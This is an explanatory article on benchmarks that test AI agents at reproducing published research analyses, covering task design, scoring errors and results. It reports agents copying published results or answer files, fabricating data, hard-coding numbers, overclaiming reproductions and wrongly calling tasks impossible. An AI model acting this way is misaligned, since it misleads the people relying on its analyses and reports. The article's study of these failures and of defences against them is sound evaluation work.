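# Testing AI Agents on Published Research Analyses: Tasks Built from Papers and How Their Answers Are Checked

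## What does it mean to test an AI agent on a published analysis?

In much scientific research, a researcher takes a file of measurements or records, runs calculations on it and publishes a number, such as the effect of a drug or of a school reform. AI researchers now turn such studies into tests. An AI system receives a study's data and a question, analyses the data and submits a result, which a scorer compares with what the study reported. People already use AI systems to analyse data, and the tests are meant to show how far they can rely on the results.

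A large language model, the technology behind chatbots, produces only text. An agent is a language model that works in steps with tools. For example, it opens a data file, writes a program, runs it, reads the output or error message and decides what to do next. The software around the model, which developers call the scaffold or harness, passes the model its instructions, executes the commands it writes, returns the results and enforces limits on time and cost.

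Evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold together (Anthropic, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*). The scaffold can greatly affect the results. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents redo the statistical analyses of 48 social-science papers. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ran in the OpenCode scaffold, 91% of the effects it estimated had the same sign, positive or negative, as the published ones. When it ran in another scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, 78% did. Guessing "positive" every time would have matched 68%. The OpenCode runs also used far more computation, which probably explains some of the gap.

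A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks for comparing AI systems, and a benchmark score is usually the share of tasks that an agent passes. An agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so the score also depends on how the designers count attempts. Anthropic calculates that an agent that passes a task 75% of the time will pass it on three attempts in a row only about 42% of the time. It will pass at least once in three attempts about 98% of the time.

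### From raw data to a reported number

An invented study illustrates the agent's task. An economist wants to know whether an evening tutoring scheme raises pupils' maths scores. The data file gives starting and final scores for 400 pupils, half of them in the scheme, and the number of sessions each tutored pupil attended.

The economist first excludes the 20 pupils in each group who never sat the final test. The economist also excludes 20 tutored pupils who came to fewer than three sessions, because they received hardly any tutoring. The remaining 160 tutored pupils average 68 points on the final test and the 180 pupils in the other group average 63, a gap of 5 points. The 20 pupils excluded for low attendance averaged 59. Including them would have lowered the tutored average to 67 and the gap to 4 points.

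The economist then chooses the variables, and could compare either final scores or progress since the start of the year. The tutored pupils started 2 points ahead, at 62 against 60, so the gap is 5 points in final scores but only 3 in progress.

The economist settles on a third option, a regression. This is a statistical model that estimates how much of the final gap the head start accounts for and takes that part away. If, among pupils in the same group, each extra point at the start goes with 0.8 extra points at the end, the estimated effect of tutoring is

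5 − (0.8 × 2) = 3.4 points.

Finally, the result depends on the software. Along with the estimate, it computes a standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample. Packages use different default formulas for the standard error, so two programs can both produce an estimate of 3.4 but lead to different conclusions about whether chance alone could explain it.

The paper reports 3.4, but other reasonable choices would have given anything from 2 to 5. The economists Dreber and Johannesson (2023) observe in *A Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility and Replicability in Economics* that testing a hypothesis always involves many such decisions. A published paper reports the result of one combination of them, possibly with a few checks on alternatives.

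Papers often don't report every choice made in the analysis. In one example from Kohler and colleagues, a data file recorded political parties as numbers, and the paper did not specify which number meant the Democrats. One agent assumed 100, while another correctly assumed 200. Another paper did not specify which of several test statistics it had used. One agent used a Python package's default, while another rebuilt by hand the version that the original software had computed and came closer to the published table.

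### Reproduction and replication

Other researchers can check the tutoring paper in four ways, which people often confuse. Dreber and Johannesson's framework, as Kohler and colleagues summarise it, first divides them by whether they use the same data or new data. One is replication, which means testing the study's claim on new data. The other three are forms of reproduction, which means obtaining the study's result again from the same data.

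The simplest check is to rerun the economist's own program on the economist's own file and see whether it produces 3.4. Dreber and Johannesson call this computational reproducibility. Success is weak evidence that the analysis is good, because the rerun repeats any mistake in the program. Even this check often fails. In a 1986 study that Dreber and Johannesson describe, three economists tried to reproduce 54 papers from one journal. They obtained data and code for nine and reproduced two.

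A second researcher might ignore the program, or never receive it, and write a new one from the description in the paper. The framework's term for this is recreate reproducibility. Kohler and colleagues tested it by giving their agents the data and a description of the methods, but no code or results. The outcome depends on the paper's description as well as on whoever rewrites the analysis. If the tutoring paper never mentions the 20 low attenders, a careful reader will keep them in and arrive at about 2.4 points (the gap of 4, less the same 1.6 for the head start). Kohler and colleagues used a language model to trace where their agents' results differed from the originals. The largest share of discrepancies came from incomplete or incorrect descriptions of the code in the papers.

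Someone may also change the analysis on purpose to test whether the conclusion holds under other defensible choices. This is called robustness reproducibility. The tutoring result is fairly robust, since every version of the analysis shows a benefit, though the largest estimate is more than twice the smallest. In this kind of test, getting a number other than 3.4 is not an error.

In the fourth activity, replication, a new team studies tutored pupils in another town, using the same design (direct replication) or a different one (conceptual replication). Only replication tests whether the claim holds beyond the original pupils, and it can fail even when the first analysis was flawless. Dreber and Johannesson interpret the large replication projects as showing that about half of the experimental findings tested in the social sciences held up in new data.

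A benchmark's name is a poor guide to which of these activities it tests. In *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), agents "replicate" astrophysics papers using the papers' own datasets, so the task is reproduction. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) involves replication in the strict sense, because its agents test published claims from the social and behavioural sciences on new data. Social scientists also call the folder of data and code that accompanies a paper a "replication package", although rerunning its contents is reproduction. Of the eleven systems that Kohler and colleagues compare, including their own, only ReplicatorBench involves new data.

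### The three parts of a task

A task built from a paper must specify what the agent receives, what it must return and how its answer is scored. In the tasks built by Ye and colleagues, for example, the agent receives the dataset, written instructions, a place to run code and the text of an astrophysics paper without the values that would reveal the answers. In one of the easiest tasks, the agent must count the stars in a catalogue that meet four conditions, one of which is lying within 250 parsecs (about 800 light years) of the Sun in the plane of the galaxy.

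The scorer compares this number with the reference answer, 864,268, which it treats as correct. Each reference answer in ReplicationBench has a tolerance, a margin within which an answer still passes, because two equally correct programs can give slightly different results through random sampling or rounding. The papers' authors set these tolerances. If a task asks for several numbers, the agent gets credit only if all of them are within tolerance.

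Changing any of the three parts changes the ability being tested. If the agent also receives the original code, as in *CORE-Bench* by Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), most of the work is getting someone else's software to run. Without the code, the agent has to understand the method well enough to program it. The agent can return a single number, a table, a program, a choice from a list or a full written report, and the scoring has to suit the type of answer.

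Benchmarks score these returns in four main ways:

- A deterministic grader, a fixed program that involves no model's judgement, checks whether the returned answer matches the published result.
- An execution check runs the agent's code and scores what the run produces.
- Rubric grading splits good work into a list of separate requirements, and a second language model, the LLM judge, usually decides which of them the submission meets, as in PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark built from machine-learning papers.
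- A multiple-choice question offers the reference answer among wrong ones, and the scorer checks which option the agent picked.

### What the scorer has to go on

Someone who gives an agent a dataset wants to know whether its analysis was sound, meaning that the choices suited the question and the data, and that the program carried them out. The scorer has only the answer or, at most, a trace, which is the record of the commands the agent ran and their output. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of the field, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) describe such benchmarks as reducing a scientific claim to one of three checks: whether the rubric passes, the output matches or the code runs. In the social sciences, they argue, a matching estimate still leaves open whether the form of the model, the control variables and the statistical inference are sound, and no automated check fully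 replaces an expert's judgement on that. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026), another survey, warns that for data agents in general, a correct final answer does not always mean that the agent performed the intended analysis.

Scoring can therefore go wrong in two directions. One is a false pass, where the scorer accepts unsound work. In an example from *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026), an agent had to compare a company's first-quarter revenue with the year before. Its headline figures came within about 0.3% of the reference answer, but it had not used the prescribed table. All 30 runs on finance questions ended in a plausible answer, but 15 used the wrong table and 27 skipped a breakdown of the figures that the task required. More crudely, agents in early trials by Kohler and colleagues often copied a paper's results when they had access to them.

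A false fail is sound work that the scorer rejects, sometimes for trivial reasons. Zheng and Hsu (2026), in *Grading the Grader*, describe a standard scorer that treats "0.2" and "0.20" as different answers. They ran one data-analysis agent on 153 numerical tasks, and a human who read the full transcripts found that 72 answers agreed with the reference. A strict grader that took the last number in the output as the answer accepted only 19 of the 72. It accepted 62 when given a better method of locating the answer, and a grader that used a language model accepted 70. None of these graders accepted an answer that the human reader had rejected. The same work would have scored 12% with the strict grader and 46% with the language-model grader. The human reader checked only whether answers agreed with the reference, not whether the analysis behind them was sound, so these results don't measure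 false passes of the kind in the revenue example.

Better number-matching would not prevent every false fail either. In the tutoring study, an agent might keep the 20 low attenders because dropping them would remove the least committed pupils from only one group and make the scheme look more effective than it is. This is a good argument, and it leads to an answer of 2.4. A grader with 3.4 as its reference answer and a narrow tolerance would fail this agent and pass one that dropped the same pupils without considering whether it should.

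One remedy is to score the method as well as the answer, as *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* recommends. Anthropic advises against checking that an agent followed a fixed sequence of steps, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not anticipate. The two positions conflict less when the task itself prescribes part of the method. In the revenue example, the task prescribed a particular table, so using another was a mistake regardless of the result. A published study seldom comes with such a rule and only records the method its authors used. A scorer that requires the same method will catch some false passes, but it will also fail analysts who had good reasons to choose a different one.

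## How is a published study turned into a task, and why start from one?

Many designers start from published studies mainly because they want the work to be real, although inventing a dataset, as with the tutoring scheme, would let them build in an undisputed answer. Siegel and colleagues contrast CORE-Bench with coding benchmarks made of toy problems, and argue that its tasks closely match what researchers have to do. In *ScienceAgentBench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked nine experts whether tasks taken from papers were realistic. The experts largely agreed that they were, and the team dropped only three of 106 tasks as unrepresentative of research in the experts' fields.

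A published study also comes with an answer, which saves the designers a lot of work. Testing whether a single paper reproduces can take a few hours, so Siegel and colleagues looked for material that would be hard for an agent but easy for them to check. Kon, Liu and colleagues (2025) had the original code and results for the tasks in *EXP-Bench*, so their human reviewers mostly just had to check that each task agreed with its source.

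Kon and colleagues also stress that their source papers have passed peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper before publication. Peer review does not ensure that a result can be reproduced. Siegel and colleagues collected earlier attempts to reproduce studies whose data and code were available, and these failed for 39 of 41 studies in geoscience, 484 of 1,008 in finance and 3 of 17 in medicine. A designer who wants a reliable reference answer therefore has to reproduce the result first.

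Published studies can also supply tasks from many fields. UniPat AI built *PaperBenchX* (2026) from 93 tasks in 12 research areas, including antenna design, chemistry and robotics. It argues that earlier reproduction benchmarks concentrated on machine learning, where most experiments use similar software. In other fields, a simulation can run without errors and produce plausible numbers while modelling the wrong physical system.

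New papers also help against contamination, the presence of a task's paper, code or answer in a model's training data. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, took their tasks from NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, and propose rebuilding the benchmark every year. But this protection weakens as developers train models on newer text, and it doesn't stop an agent from finding the paper online. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes both contamination and online lookup as a major concern for CORE-Bench, because its tasks come from published research.

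### Building CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench (2024) shows the whole process on a small scale. Siegel and colleagues started from CodeOcean, a website where researchers publish "capsules" that contain a study's code and data, along with the software needed to run them. Of the 5,090 capsules on the site, the team considered those in computer science, medicine or the social sciences that used Python or R.

A capsule also had to include a README file (a short guide to the code), run in under 45 minutes from a fairly simple command, and label its results clearly. The results had to be stable across runs, so the team rejected one capsule that gave a probability of 0.42 on the first run and 0.78 on the second. The team also had to be able to reproduce the results on its own machines. Ninety capsules met all the conditions.

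For each capsule, the team wrote questions about the output of a successful run, such as the accuracy of a model or the correlation shown in a chart. Every task has at least one question that an agent can't answer by guessing, and the agent must answer every question in the task correctly. The team ran each capsule three times to set the reference answers. Answers varied between runs for 17 of the 181 questions. For these, an agent's answer is correct if it falls within the range where a further run would land 95% of the time.

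The team then turned each paper into three tasks, 270 in all, by changing what the agent receives:

- **Easy:** the agent gets the output of a successful run and only has to find the answers in it.
- **Medium:** the agent gets the code and a Dockerfile, a recipe for rebuilding the software setup, with instructions for using it.
- **Hard:** the agent gets the code, the data and the README file, and has to install the software and work out which command to run.

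The best agent of 2024 solved 60% of the Easy tasks, 58% of the Medium ones and 21% of the Hard ones. Running the code from instructions was barely harder than reading its output, so most of the difficulty lay in setting up the software. No level required the agent to choose a statistical method. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents have since come close to full marks on a corrected version of the Hard tasks.

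Siegel and colleagues deliberately left out irreproducible papers. They wanted to test whether an agent could run a paper's code and obtain the results, not whether the paper had reported those results correctly, so they saw no need to include papers whose code did not work.

### From a paper to a confirmed answer

Most designers have no collection like CodeOcean to draw on and must find suitable papers themselves. For *PRBench* (2026), physics research groups nominated papers from their own fields. Kon and colleagues looked for influential machine-learning papers, using citation counts and the number of users who had bookmarked the code. Among computer-systems papers, *DeployBench* (2026) prioritizes those that have passed artifact evaluation, a separate review of a paper's code and data.

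The next step is to check that the data and code are available. Salunkhe and colleagues count a file as available only if a program can fetch it, which excludes anything behind a paywall, a sign-up form or a permission request. The pipeline in *NatureBench* (2026), a benchmark built from papers in the Nature family of journals, checks availability first from descriptions of the data and then again on the downloaded files.

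A paper usually reports many results, so the designers must also pick one to test. Salunkhe and colleagues choose the experiment that needs the fewest resources while still supporting the paper's central claim. For a paper on adapting image-recognition models, for example, the target is an accuracy of 79.42% on one set of satellite images. Because of this choice, an agent may reproduce the claim only at its smallest scale. Salunkhe and colleagues set the target and the passing mark before any agent runs, so they can't adjust them to suit the agents' results.

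Designers put very different amounts of effort into confirming the answer. In PRBench, experts reproduce each paper from start to finish, and their own code and output become the reference. UniPat AI has an expert write a solution and run it, then run it again in a clean copy of the environment to make sure it doesn't depend on leftover files. The expert also runs the scorer on good, partly good and invalid solutions to see whether it can tell them apart, and two other experts review the task. All this took more than 1,000 hours, about ten per task.

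*Fisher-R1* (2026) describes a cheaper method for tasks about statistical tests. An agent reruns the paper's analysis, and the pipeline keeps a claim only if the reported result matches a computation that ran. It discards failed and ambiguous cases, and experts check the remaining claims. As with any rerun, a match doesn't show that the test was suitable.

In ScienceAgentBench, the agent must write a program, and the designers decide what its output has to achieve, so the reference doesn't have to be a number from the paper. Nine graduate students searched for papers with public code and picked out pieces that could stand alone. For each piece, they prepared the data, adapted the code into a reference program, wrote a script to test for success, and then wrote the instructions. In one task, the agent trains a model to predict whether drugs are toxic and whether regulators have approved them.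 The agent can use any method, and it passes if the model scores at least 0.77 on a standard measure of predictive accuracy.

The students began with 110 tasks and finished with 102, from 44 papers. They dropped four that were slow or hard to set up, three that the experts found unrepresentative, and one whose result was hard to repeat. The team also rewrote 41 sets of instructions after the experts' review, and corrected 29 tasks after students checked each other's work and reran the programs.

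Chen and colleagues also had to change the data because some agents reached the answer without doing the analysis. An agent asked to build a predictive model might open the file of correct answers and copy them. The team replaced those answers with dummy values. Where possible, it also removed five data points from each test set, so that the output of a memorised program that downloads the original data would no longer fit the task.

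### What the agent receives

Designers can choose which parts of a study to withhold and how much of each. *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) varies the amount of missing code in a benchmark called AutoExperiment. (The paper uses "replication" to mean reproduction with rewritten code.) Each task uses working code from one of four machine-learning papers, with between one and five functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) removed. The agent receives the paper without its numerical results, fills in the missing code and runs the experiment. Its results must come within 5% of those from the original code.

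Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, passed 36.5% of the tasks with one function missing and 9.6% with two missing. With one function missing, an agent using GPT-4o did almost as well without the paper (34.1%) as with it (35.3%), because it could often infer the missing part from the surrounding code. With four functions missing, it solved no tasks without the paper. The one-function tasks therefore test whether an agent can complete a program, but give little evidence of whether it can turn a written method into code.

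EXP-Bench gives the agent a research question, an outline of the method and the paper's code, but withholds the paper itself and any code files that would reveal the solution. The agent has to design the experiment, write and run the missing code, and draw a conclusion. Since the paper and earlier versions of the code are often easy to find, a language model checks the agent's logs for signs that it opened the paper, went back to an older version of the code or made up data. In 2025, the best agent got every part correct, with code that ran, in only 0.5% of the experiments it was checked on.

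Other designers withhold the method. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) give the agent the data, the scoring program and the older methods used for comparison in the paper, and ask it to invent a better one. NatureBench hides both the method and the paper's identity, and measures whether the agent can match or beat the published score. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) tells the agent only what earlier research had found and what problem remained unsolved. These tasks don't test reproduction, because an agent can succeed with a method that the paper's authors never considered.

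UniPat AI, by contrast, leaves the published values in the paper. The agent must submit a program that regenerates the evidence, and a scorer reruns the program from scratch, so copying the published values would earn little credit. The scoring criteria and tolerances stay hidden.

Designers must also decide how much of the computing environment to prepare. Garikaparthi and colleagues provide containers, sealed software setups that run the same way on different machines, so that a missing library doesn't look like a lack of research ability. Salunkhe and colleagues provide no prepared setup, because researchers who reproduce a paper have to build one too. An agent that understands an analysis but can't set up the software for it could therefore pass with a container and fail without one.

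### Letting language models build the tasks

Building tasks by hand is slow. Chen and colleagues estimate that a trained annotator needs at least 2.5 to 3 hours just to adapt an existing program. *AutoSDT* (Li, Moussa and colleagues, 2025) automates the whole process with language models. Starting from a few keywords, the models search for research code, select programs that analyse scientific data and rewrite them until they run on their own. A model then reads each finished program and writes instructions for it. The pipeline produced 5,404 tasks at about $0.55 each, compared with at least $20 for a task made by hand.

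Nine experts checked 256 of these tasks. They judged 93% of the tasks realistic and 92.2% of the programs correct, but only 73.4% of the instructions clear and complete. One task asked for the Rossby radius, a length used in ocean and atmospheric science, and gave a latitude and longitude but not the other quantities needed, such as buoyancy. A program can contain such details without anyone noticing that the instructions lack them. An agent then has to guess, and a sensible guess may count as a failure. Li and colleagues made the tasks mainly for training models, where some errors are tolerable. In a test, the same errors would lower agents' scores even when the agents had made no mistakes.

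Models also make mistakes when they read papers. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) calls such errors inevitable when models extract test examples from PDF files. Human annotators had to correct examples against the papers, and they removed some for fabricated results or unfair comparisons.

NatureBench shows how many faults can survive automated checking. Language-model agents ran every stage of construction, people confirmed important corrections, and each finished task went through 36 automated checks. This process produced about 160 tasks. The designers discovered leaked answers, distorted task descriptions and missing data only when agents tried to solve the tasks. They then gave agents the original papers and asked them to reproduce the methods. As a result, the designers removed 45 tasks and repaired 17 others. The final set had 90 tasks.

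Even some of those 90 tasks lack a demonstrated solution. One agent came within 5% of the published score, or beat it, on 30 tasks, and another did so on 21. Both succeeded on 16 of the same tasks, which leaves 55 that neither reproduced. The designers attribute this to the agents' abilities and the limits on time and computing power. They may well be right, but a successful run would be better evidence that a task can be solved within those limits.

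A compromise is to automate only the repetitive work. For *Imaging-101* (2026), a coding model reran the original code, reorganised it and drafted tests, while 12 experts compared the results with the publications and decided whether to accept, revise or reject each task.

### Which studies are left out

Every step of construction removes papers, and those that remain are not typical. NatureBench began with about 5,500 papers from ten journals, of which about 2,500 were research articles. About 200 passed the filters, which required a machine-learning problem, a claim to the best score so far, automatic scoring and complete public data. The filters also excluded laboratory experiments and pure theory. Three journals, all focused on methods or computation, supplied 78 of the final 90 tasks, and four of the ten supplied none. A benchmark can therefore cover many fields while testing only one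 kind of work within them.

The remaining papers also tend to be unusually well documented. PRBench includes only papers that describe their methods fully enough to be reproduced without relying heavily on other sources. Kim and colleagues chose papers that other researchers had already replicated, with well-kept code that closely followed the text. Poor descriptions were the main source of discrepancies for Kohler and colleagues' agents, so selecting clearly described papers removes much of the difficulty.

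CORE-Bench has a similar problem. Every task has a correct answer, so the benchmark never tests whether an agent can tell a fault in the paper from its own mistake. Siegel and colleagues suggest that journal editors could use agents to check whether submitted papers reproduce. Those agents would need to make this distinction, because an editor doesn't know in advance whether a paper's code works. An agent that kept changing the code until it produced some result could do well on CORE-Bench and still be useless to an editor.

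Siegel and colleagues point out that their selection criteria make the tasks clearer and ensure that a high score is possible. If people have already reproduced a result, an agent's failure to do so is probably due to the agent. For a paper whose results can't be reproduced, the scorer would need a different reference answer, such as an expert's account of what is wrong.

The scores seem to carry over to other subjects. Nadgir and colleagues built a version of CORE-Bench with 19 tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, and the best agents again came close to full marks. However, the team started with 30 candidate tasks and removed or repaired the faulty ones, so the result is much weaker evidence of how agents handle badly documented papers than of how they handle new fields.

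The main criticism of this approach, made by Salunkhe and colleagues, is that a benchmark made only of papers with working code doesn't measure how agents handle other papers. They used a language model to classify a sample of NeurIPS 2025 papers by whether code, data and a trained model had been released. Of the 687 papers it could fully verify, 33% came with all three, 44% lacked only the trained model, and 13% had no code. RECLAIM takes roughly equal numbers of papers from each of these groups, so its overall score gives papers without code more weight than their share of the conference. Agents did worst on those papers.

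RECLAIM still excludes experiments that need paid online services or more than 96 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. It also requires public data, even when the code is missing, so a study of confidential patient records would be excluded however carefully its analysis was documented.

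## How much of a published analysis can agents reproduce today?

Agents can now rerun nearly all the test analyses whose code is known to work. They do much worse when they have to write the code themselves. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), Falck, Sabri and colleagues compare reproduction benchmarks by how much of the original work the agent receives, and see a trade-off. The more it receives, the easier its work is to score, but the less the task resembles reproducing a paper. (Their own tasks give an agent one hour to redo a figure from a paper that has that figure blacked out.)

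### With the authors' code and data

CORE-Bench v1.1, the corrected version of the Hard tasks, came out in June 2026. It has 39 tasks: 16 from medicine, 13 from computer science and 10 from the social sciences. The agent still has to get each paper's code running with little more than a README file.

Nadgir and colleagues tested 20 combinations of model, scaffold and settings. The best combination, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent, a scaffold built by the benchmark's designers, solved all 39 tasks. Five other combinations, all OpenAI models in the company's Codex scaffold, solved 38 (97.4%). With so few tasks, a perfect score is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 91%, so the benchmark can't rank the top combinations.

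The scaffold still affects results a great deal. GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the tasks in Codex but only 51% in CORE-Agent. Opus 4.6 solved 100% in CORE-Agent but 82% in OpenCode. Nadgir and colleagues traced 56 failures to their causes. In CORE-Agent, the most common cause was computing the wrong quantity. In OpenCode, agents mostly ran out of time, gave up or failed to install the software.

The Princeton team that runs the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard declared its original tasks solved after an outside researcher, Nicholas Carlini, ran Claude Opus 4.5 in a scaffold based on Claude Code. The model did far better there than in the CORE-Agent scaffold, especially once the team had corrected some grading errors by hand. The scaffold and grading errors therefore accounted for part of the earlier shortfall.

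The version for other fields has ten tasks from engineering, five from physics, and two each from economics and computer science. Nadgir and colleagues ran 12 configurations on it, all in Codex. The configurations scored between 84% and 100%, a gap of only three tasks out of 19. GPT-5.1 solved one more task than the newer GPT-5.4 at the same reasoning setting, which suggests that chance explains much of the difference in scores.

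An accurate agent can still be poor at judging which of its answers are right. Nadgir and colleagues ran five of the Codex agents another five times on v1.1 and asked for their confidence after each task. The agents were right 93% of the time, but their average stated confidence was 32%. Their confidence was also no better than random guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones, so a user could not have relied on the agents to identify the 7% of answers that were wrong.

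### With the data but not the code

The main evidence from the social sciences is the April 2026 study by Kohler and colleagues. A language model read each paper and wrote a description of its methods for the agents to work from. The pipeline also emptied the paper's tables, keeping the row and column labels. For each table, the agent then had to write a program that filled in the blanks from the data.

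The 48 papers came from leading economics and political science journals. The Institute for Replication, which organises large-scale checks of published social science, had already classed all of them as fully reproducible. They contained 222 tables with 5,149 regression coefficients, which express estimated effects. Most of the original programs were in Stata or R. None were in Python, the language the agents used, so an agent could not simply have repeated a program it had memorised.

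On average, the agents produced 82% of the coefficients, and the accuracy figures cover only those. The best agent got the sign right for 91% of the coefficients it produced. A stricter test is whether the agent's estimate lies within the original's 95% confidence interval, which extends about two standard errors on either side of the original estimate. More than 80% of the best agent's estimates fell within it, as did more than half of the worst agent's.

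This measure can still pass an agent that made a mistake in the analysis. If the standard error in the tutoring study were 1.2 points, the interval around the published estimate of 3.4 would run from about 1.0 to 5.8. An agent that kept the pupils with low attendance and got 2.4 would pass, and so would one that ignored the tutored pupils' head start and got 5.

Whole tables were harder to reproduce. The best agents produced numbers typically within 2% of the original for just over a fifth of tables, and within 20% for more than 60%. Some of the largest errors came from trivial mismatches, such as a paper reporting dollars when its data file was in cents. The scoring system did not allow for these mismatches, so the scores understate how well the agents did.

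Results also varied when the same agent repeated the same work. Kohler and colleagues ran each of two agents three times on 20 of the papers. Grades for more than 80% of the tables changed by at most one letter between runs, on a scale based on percentage error. But about half of the individual coefficients differed significantly between runs.

The agents might have seen the published results in training. To test this, Kohler and colleagues compared five papers published before the models' knowledge cutoff with five published after it, and found no significant difference. Ten papers are too few to rule out a modest effect.

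### Rebuilding calculations in physics

ReplicationBench (October 2025) also gives agents the data along with the paper, but its tasks can take much more work than fitting a regression. It has 111 tasks from 20 astrophysics papers, and Ye and colleagues estimated that each would take a specialist between a few minutes and several weeks. In one of the hardest, the agent has to implement a fast method for calculating the gravitational forces in a simulated universe and measure its error against a high-precision calculation.

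The best of seven models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 22% on average, or 19% when harder tasks counted for more. The other six scored between 14% and 19% without that weighting. Sonnet 4.5 would have scored 39% if only its best attempt at each paper counted, so it could do many tasks that it usually failed. A few correct answers may have been guessed or remembered, since Sonnet 4.5 still got about 5% right when Ye and colleagues took away the tools for running code.

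Agents also gave up early. They had up to six hours, but the median run took 40 minutes with Sonnet 4.5 and two minutes with OpenAI's o4-mini. They often claimed, wrongly, that a task was impossible or needed too much computing power.

*PRBench* (March 2026) provides even less. The agent receives a physics paper and instructions, and has to program the simulation or other calculation from scratch. Its 30 tasks cover 11 subfields, and a grading agent marks each attempt on four things:

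| Part of the mark | Weight | Best agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the method | 5% | 78% |
| Correct code | 30% | 43% |
| Accurate results | 60% | 21% |
| Delivering everything requested | 5% | 92% |

The best agent, GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex, had a weighted average score of 34%. A complete success required more than 90% on all four parts, and no agent achieved that on any task. The agents understood the papers fairly well and handed in nearly everything requested, but most of the numbers were wrong. Some agents coded a formula incorrectly or could not debug a simulation. Others made up data to fill the required files.

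The models were not the main reason for these low scores. The same combination of GPT-5.3-Codex and Codex solved 97.4% of CORE-Bench v1.1. GPT-5 scored 85% on CORE-Bench v1.1 and 18% on ReplicationBench, although in a simpler scaffold.

No scores for newer models seem to have appeared on either physics benchmark, so both sets of results are probably out of date. The closest recent evidence comes from *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), a different kind of test in which the agent isn't given a paper. For this benchmark, 42 physicists turned their own research into 56 tasks. The agent receives a brief like one a supervisor might give at the start of a project, and has to choose a method, carry out the research, and submit numerical results and a manuscript.

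You et al. tested 22 models, including GPT-6 Astra, in November 2026. The best configuration passed 46 of 168 attempts, or 27.4%. To pass, an attempt had to get the numbers right and meet every requirement that the task's author considered essential. In PRBench, agents failed every task even when given the paper, so newer models would very likely do better, but the two sets of tasks are too different to show by how much.

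### RECLAIM: what the authors released

These benchmarks differ in so many ways that the effect of missing code is hard to isolate. RECLAIM (September 2026) comes closer, because Salunkhe and colleagues used the same agents and the same scorer for 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers that differ in what their authors released. The papers fall into three tiers:

- **Run** (34 papers): the authors released code, data and a trained model.
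- **Retrain** (33 papers): there is no trained model, so the agent has to train one.
- **Reimplement** (33 papers): there is no code, so the agent has to write it.

For 62 papers, the target is a specific number fixed in advance. The agent must match it within the authors' stated tolerance, or within 5% if they gave none. For most of the other papers, the agent must beat a stated baseline or reach a threshold.

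The agent receives the target value but has to work out from the paper which experimental settings produced it. Because the agent could copy that value, comparing its answer with the target is useless as a check, so a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, audits every run. The auditor treats the agent's report as unverified and traces each number to the command that produced it. It also checks that the agent used the right data and settings. It can recalculate a result from saved output, but it does not repeat the experiment.

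The auditor scores each run from 0 to 10, and 8 or more counts as a reproduction. A run scores zero if the agent copies a number from the paper or writes one directly into the code. Fifty-five runs scored zero for this or another breach of integrity.

Three people also graded the 396 runs that started, without seeing the auditor's scores. If their judgements are taken as correct, the auditor had an F1 of 0.82 at identifying reproductions. F1 combines the share of runs accepted by the auditor that people also accepted with the share of runs accepted by people that the auditor also accepted. The auditor accepted 73 runs. If people had also accepted 73, an F1 of 0.82 would mean that about 60 runs were accepted by both. The total could therefore be about right even though a fair number of individual verdicts were wrong. Because only one person graded each run, the comparison doesn't show how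 often two people would have disagreed.

The agents' own reports were much less reliable. They claimed 128 reproductions in total. The agent using MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43, but the auditor confirmed only 10 for that agent. The agent using DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported, claiming 19 when the auditor confirmed 27.

Each agent had one attempt at each paper, for 400 attempts in all. The table shows the share that the auditor confirmed.

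| Model | Run | Retrain | Reimplement | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 27% | 12% | 27% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 26% | 27% | 15% | 23% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 15% | 18% | 6% | 13% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 9% | 15% | 6% | 10% |
| All four | 23% | 22% | 10% | 18% |

Missing code cut the four agents' combined success rate by more than half, while a missing trained model made almost no difference. The best rate in each tier fell as authors released less, from 41% to 27% to 15%, but only DeepSeek-V4-Flash declined at each step, and its drop from Run to Retrain could be due to chance.

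The four models were not the strongest of their time. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so the results are a poor guide to what the best agents could do in September 2026.

Weaker models are probably one reason scores were so far below CORE-Bench's even in the Run tier, but the tasks also differ. Unlike CORE-Bench's answers, RECLAIM's targets have never been reproduced on the computers the agents used, so some may be impossible to reproduce there. In 76 runs, the agent followed the right procedure and still missed the target. Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell how many of those misses were the agent's fault and how many came from random variation, different hardware or an error in the paper. Some software packages also had no ready-made version for the cluster's processors, which caused five of MiniMax-M2.7's eight installation failures in the Run tier.

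Agents rarely failed for lack of computing time. Failed attempts used on average 29% of their budget, and all the runs together used 1,888 of the 10,208 GPU hours available. On the 12 most demanding papers, the agents used 6% of their budget and reproduced one result in 48 attempts.

The most common mistake, made in 63 runs, was writing a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In one case, an agent rebuilt the standard method that the paper used for comparison. Its version reached 54.2% accuracy, while the paper reported 61.4%, a clear sign that something was wrong. The agent carried on anyway, and its final result was 40.8% against a target of 65.9%. In successful runs without usable code, agents tended to check the parts they had rebuilt before devoting computing time to them.

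### Agents beside human researchers

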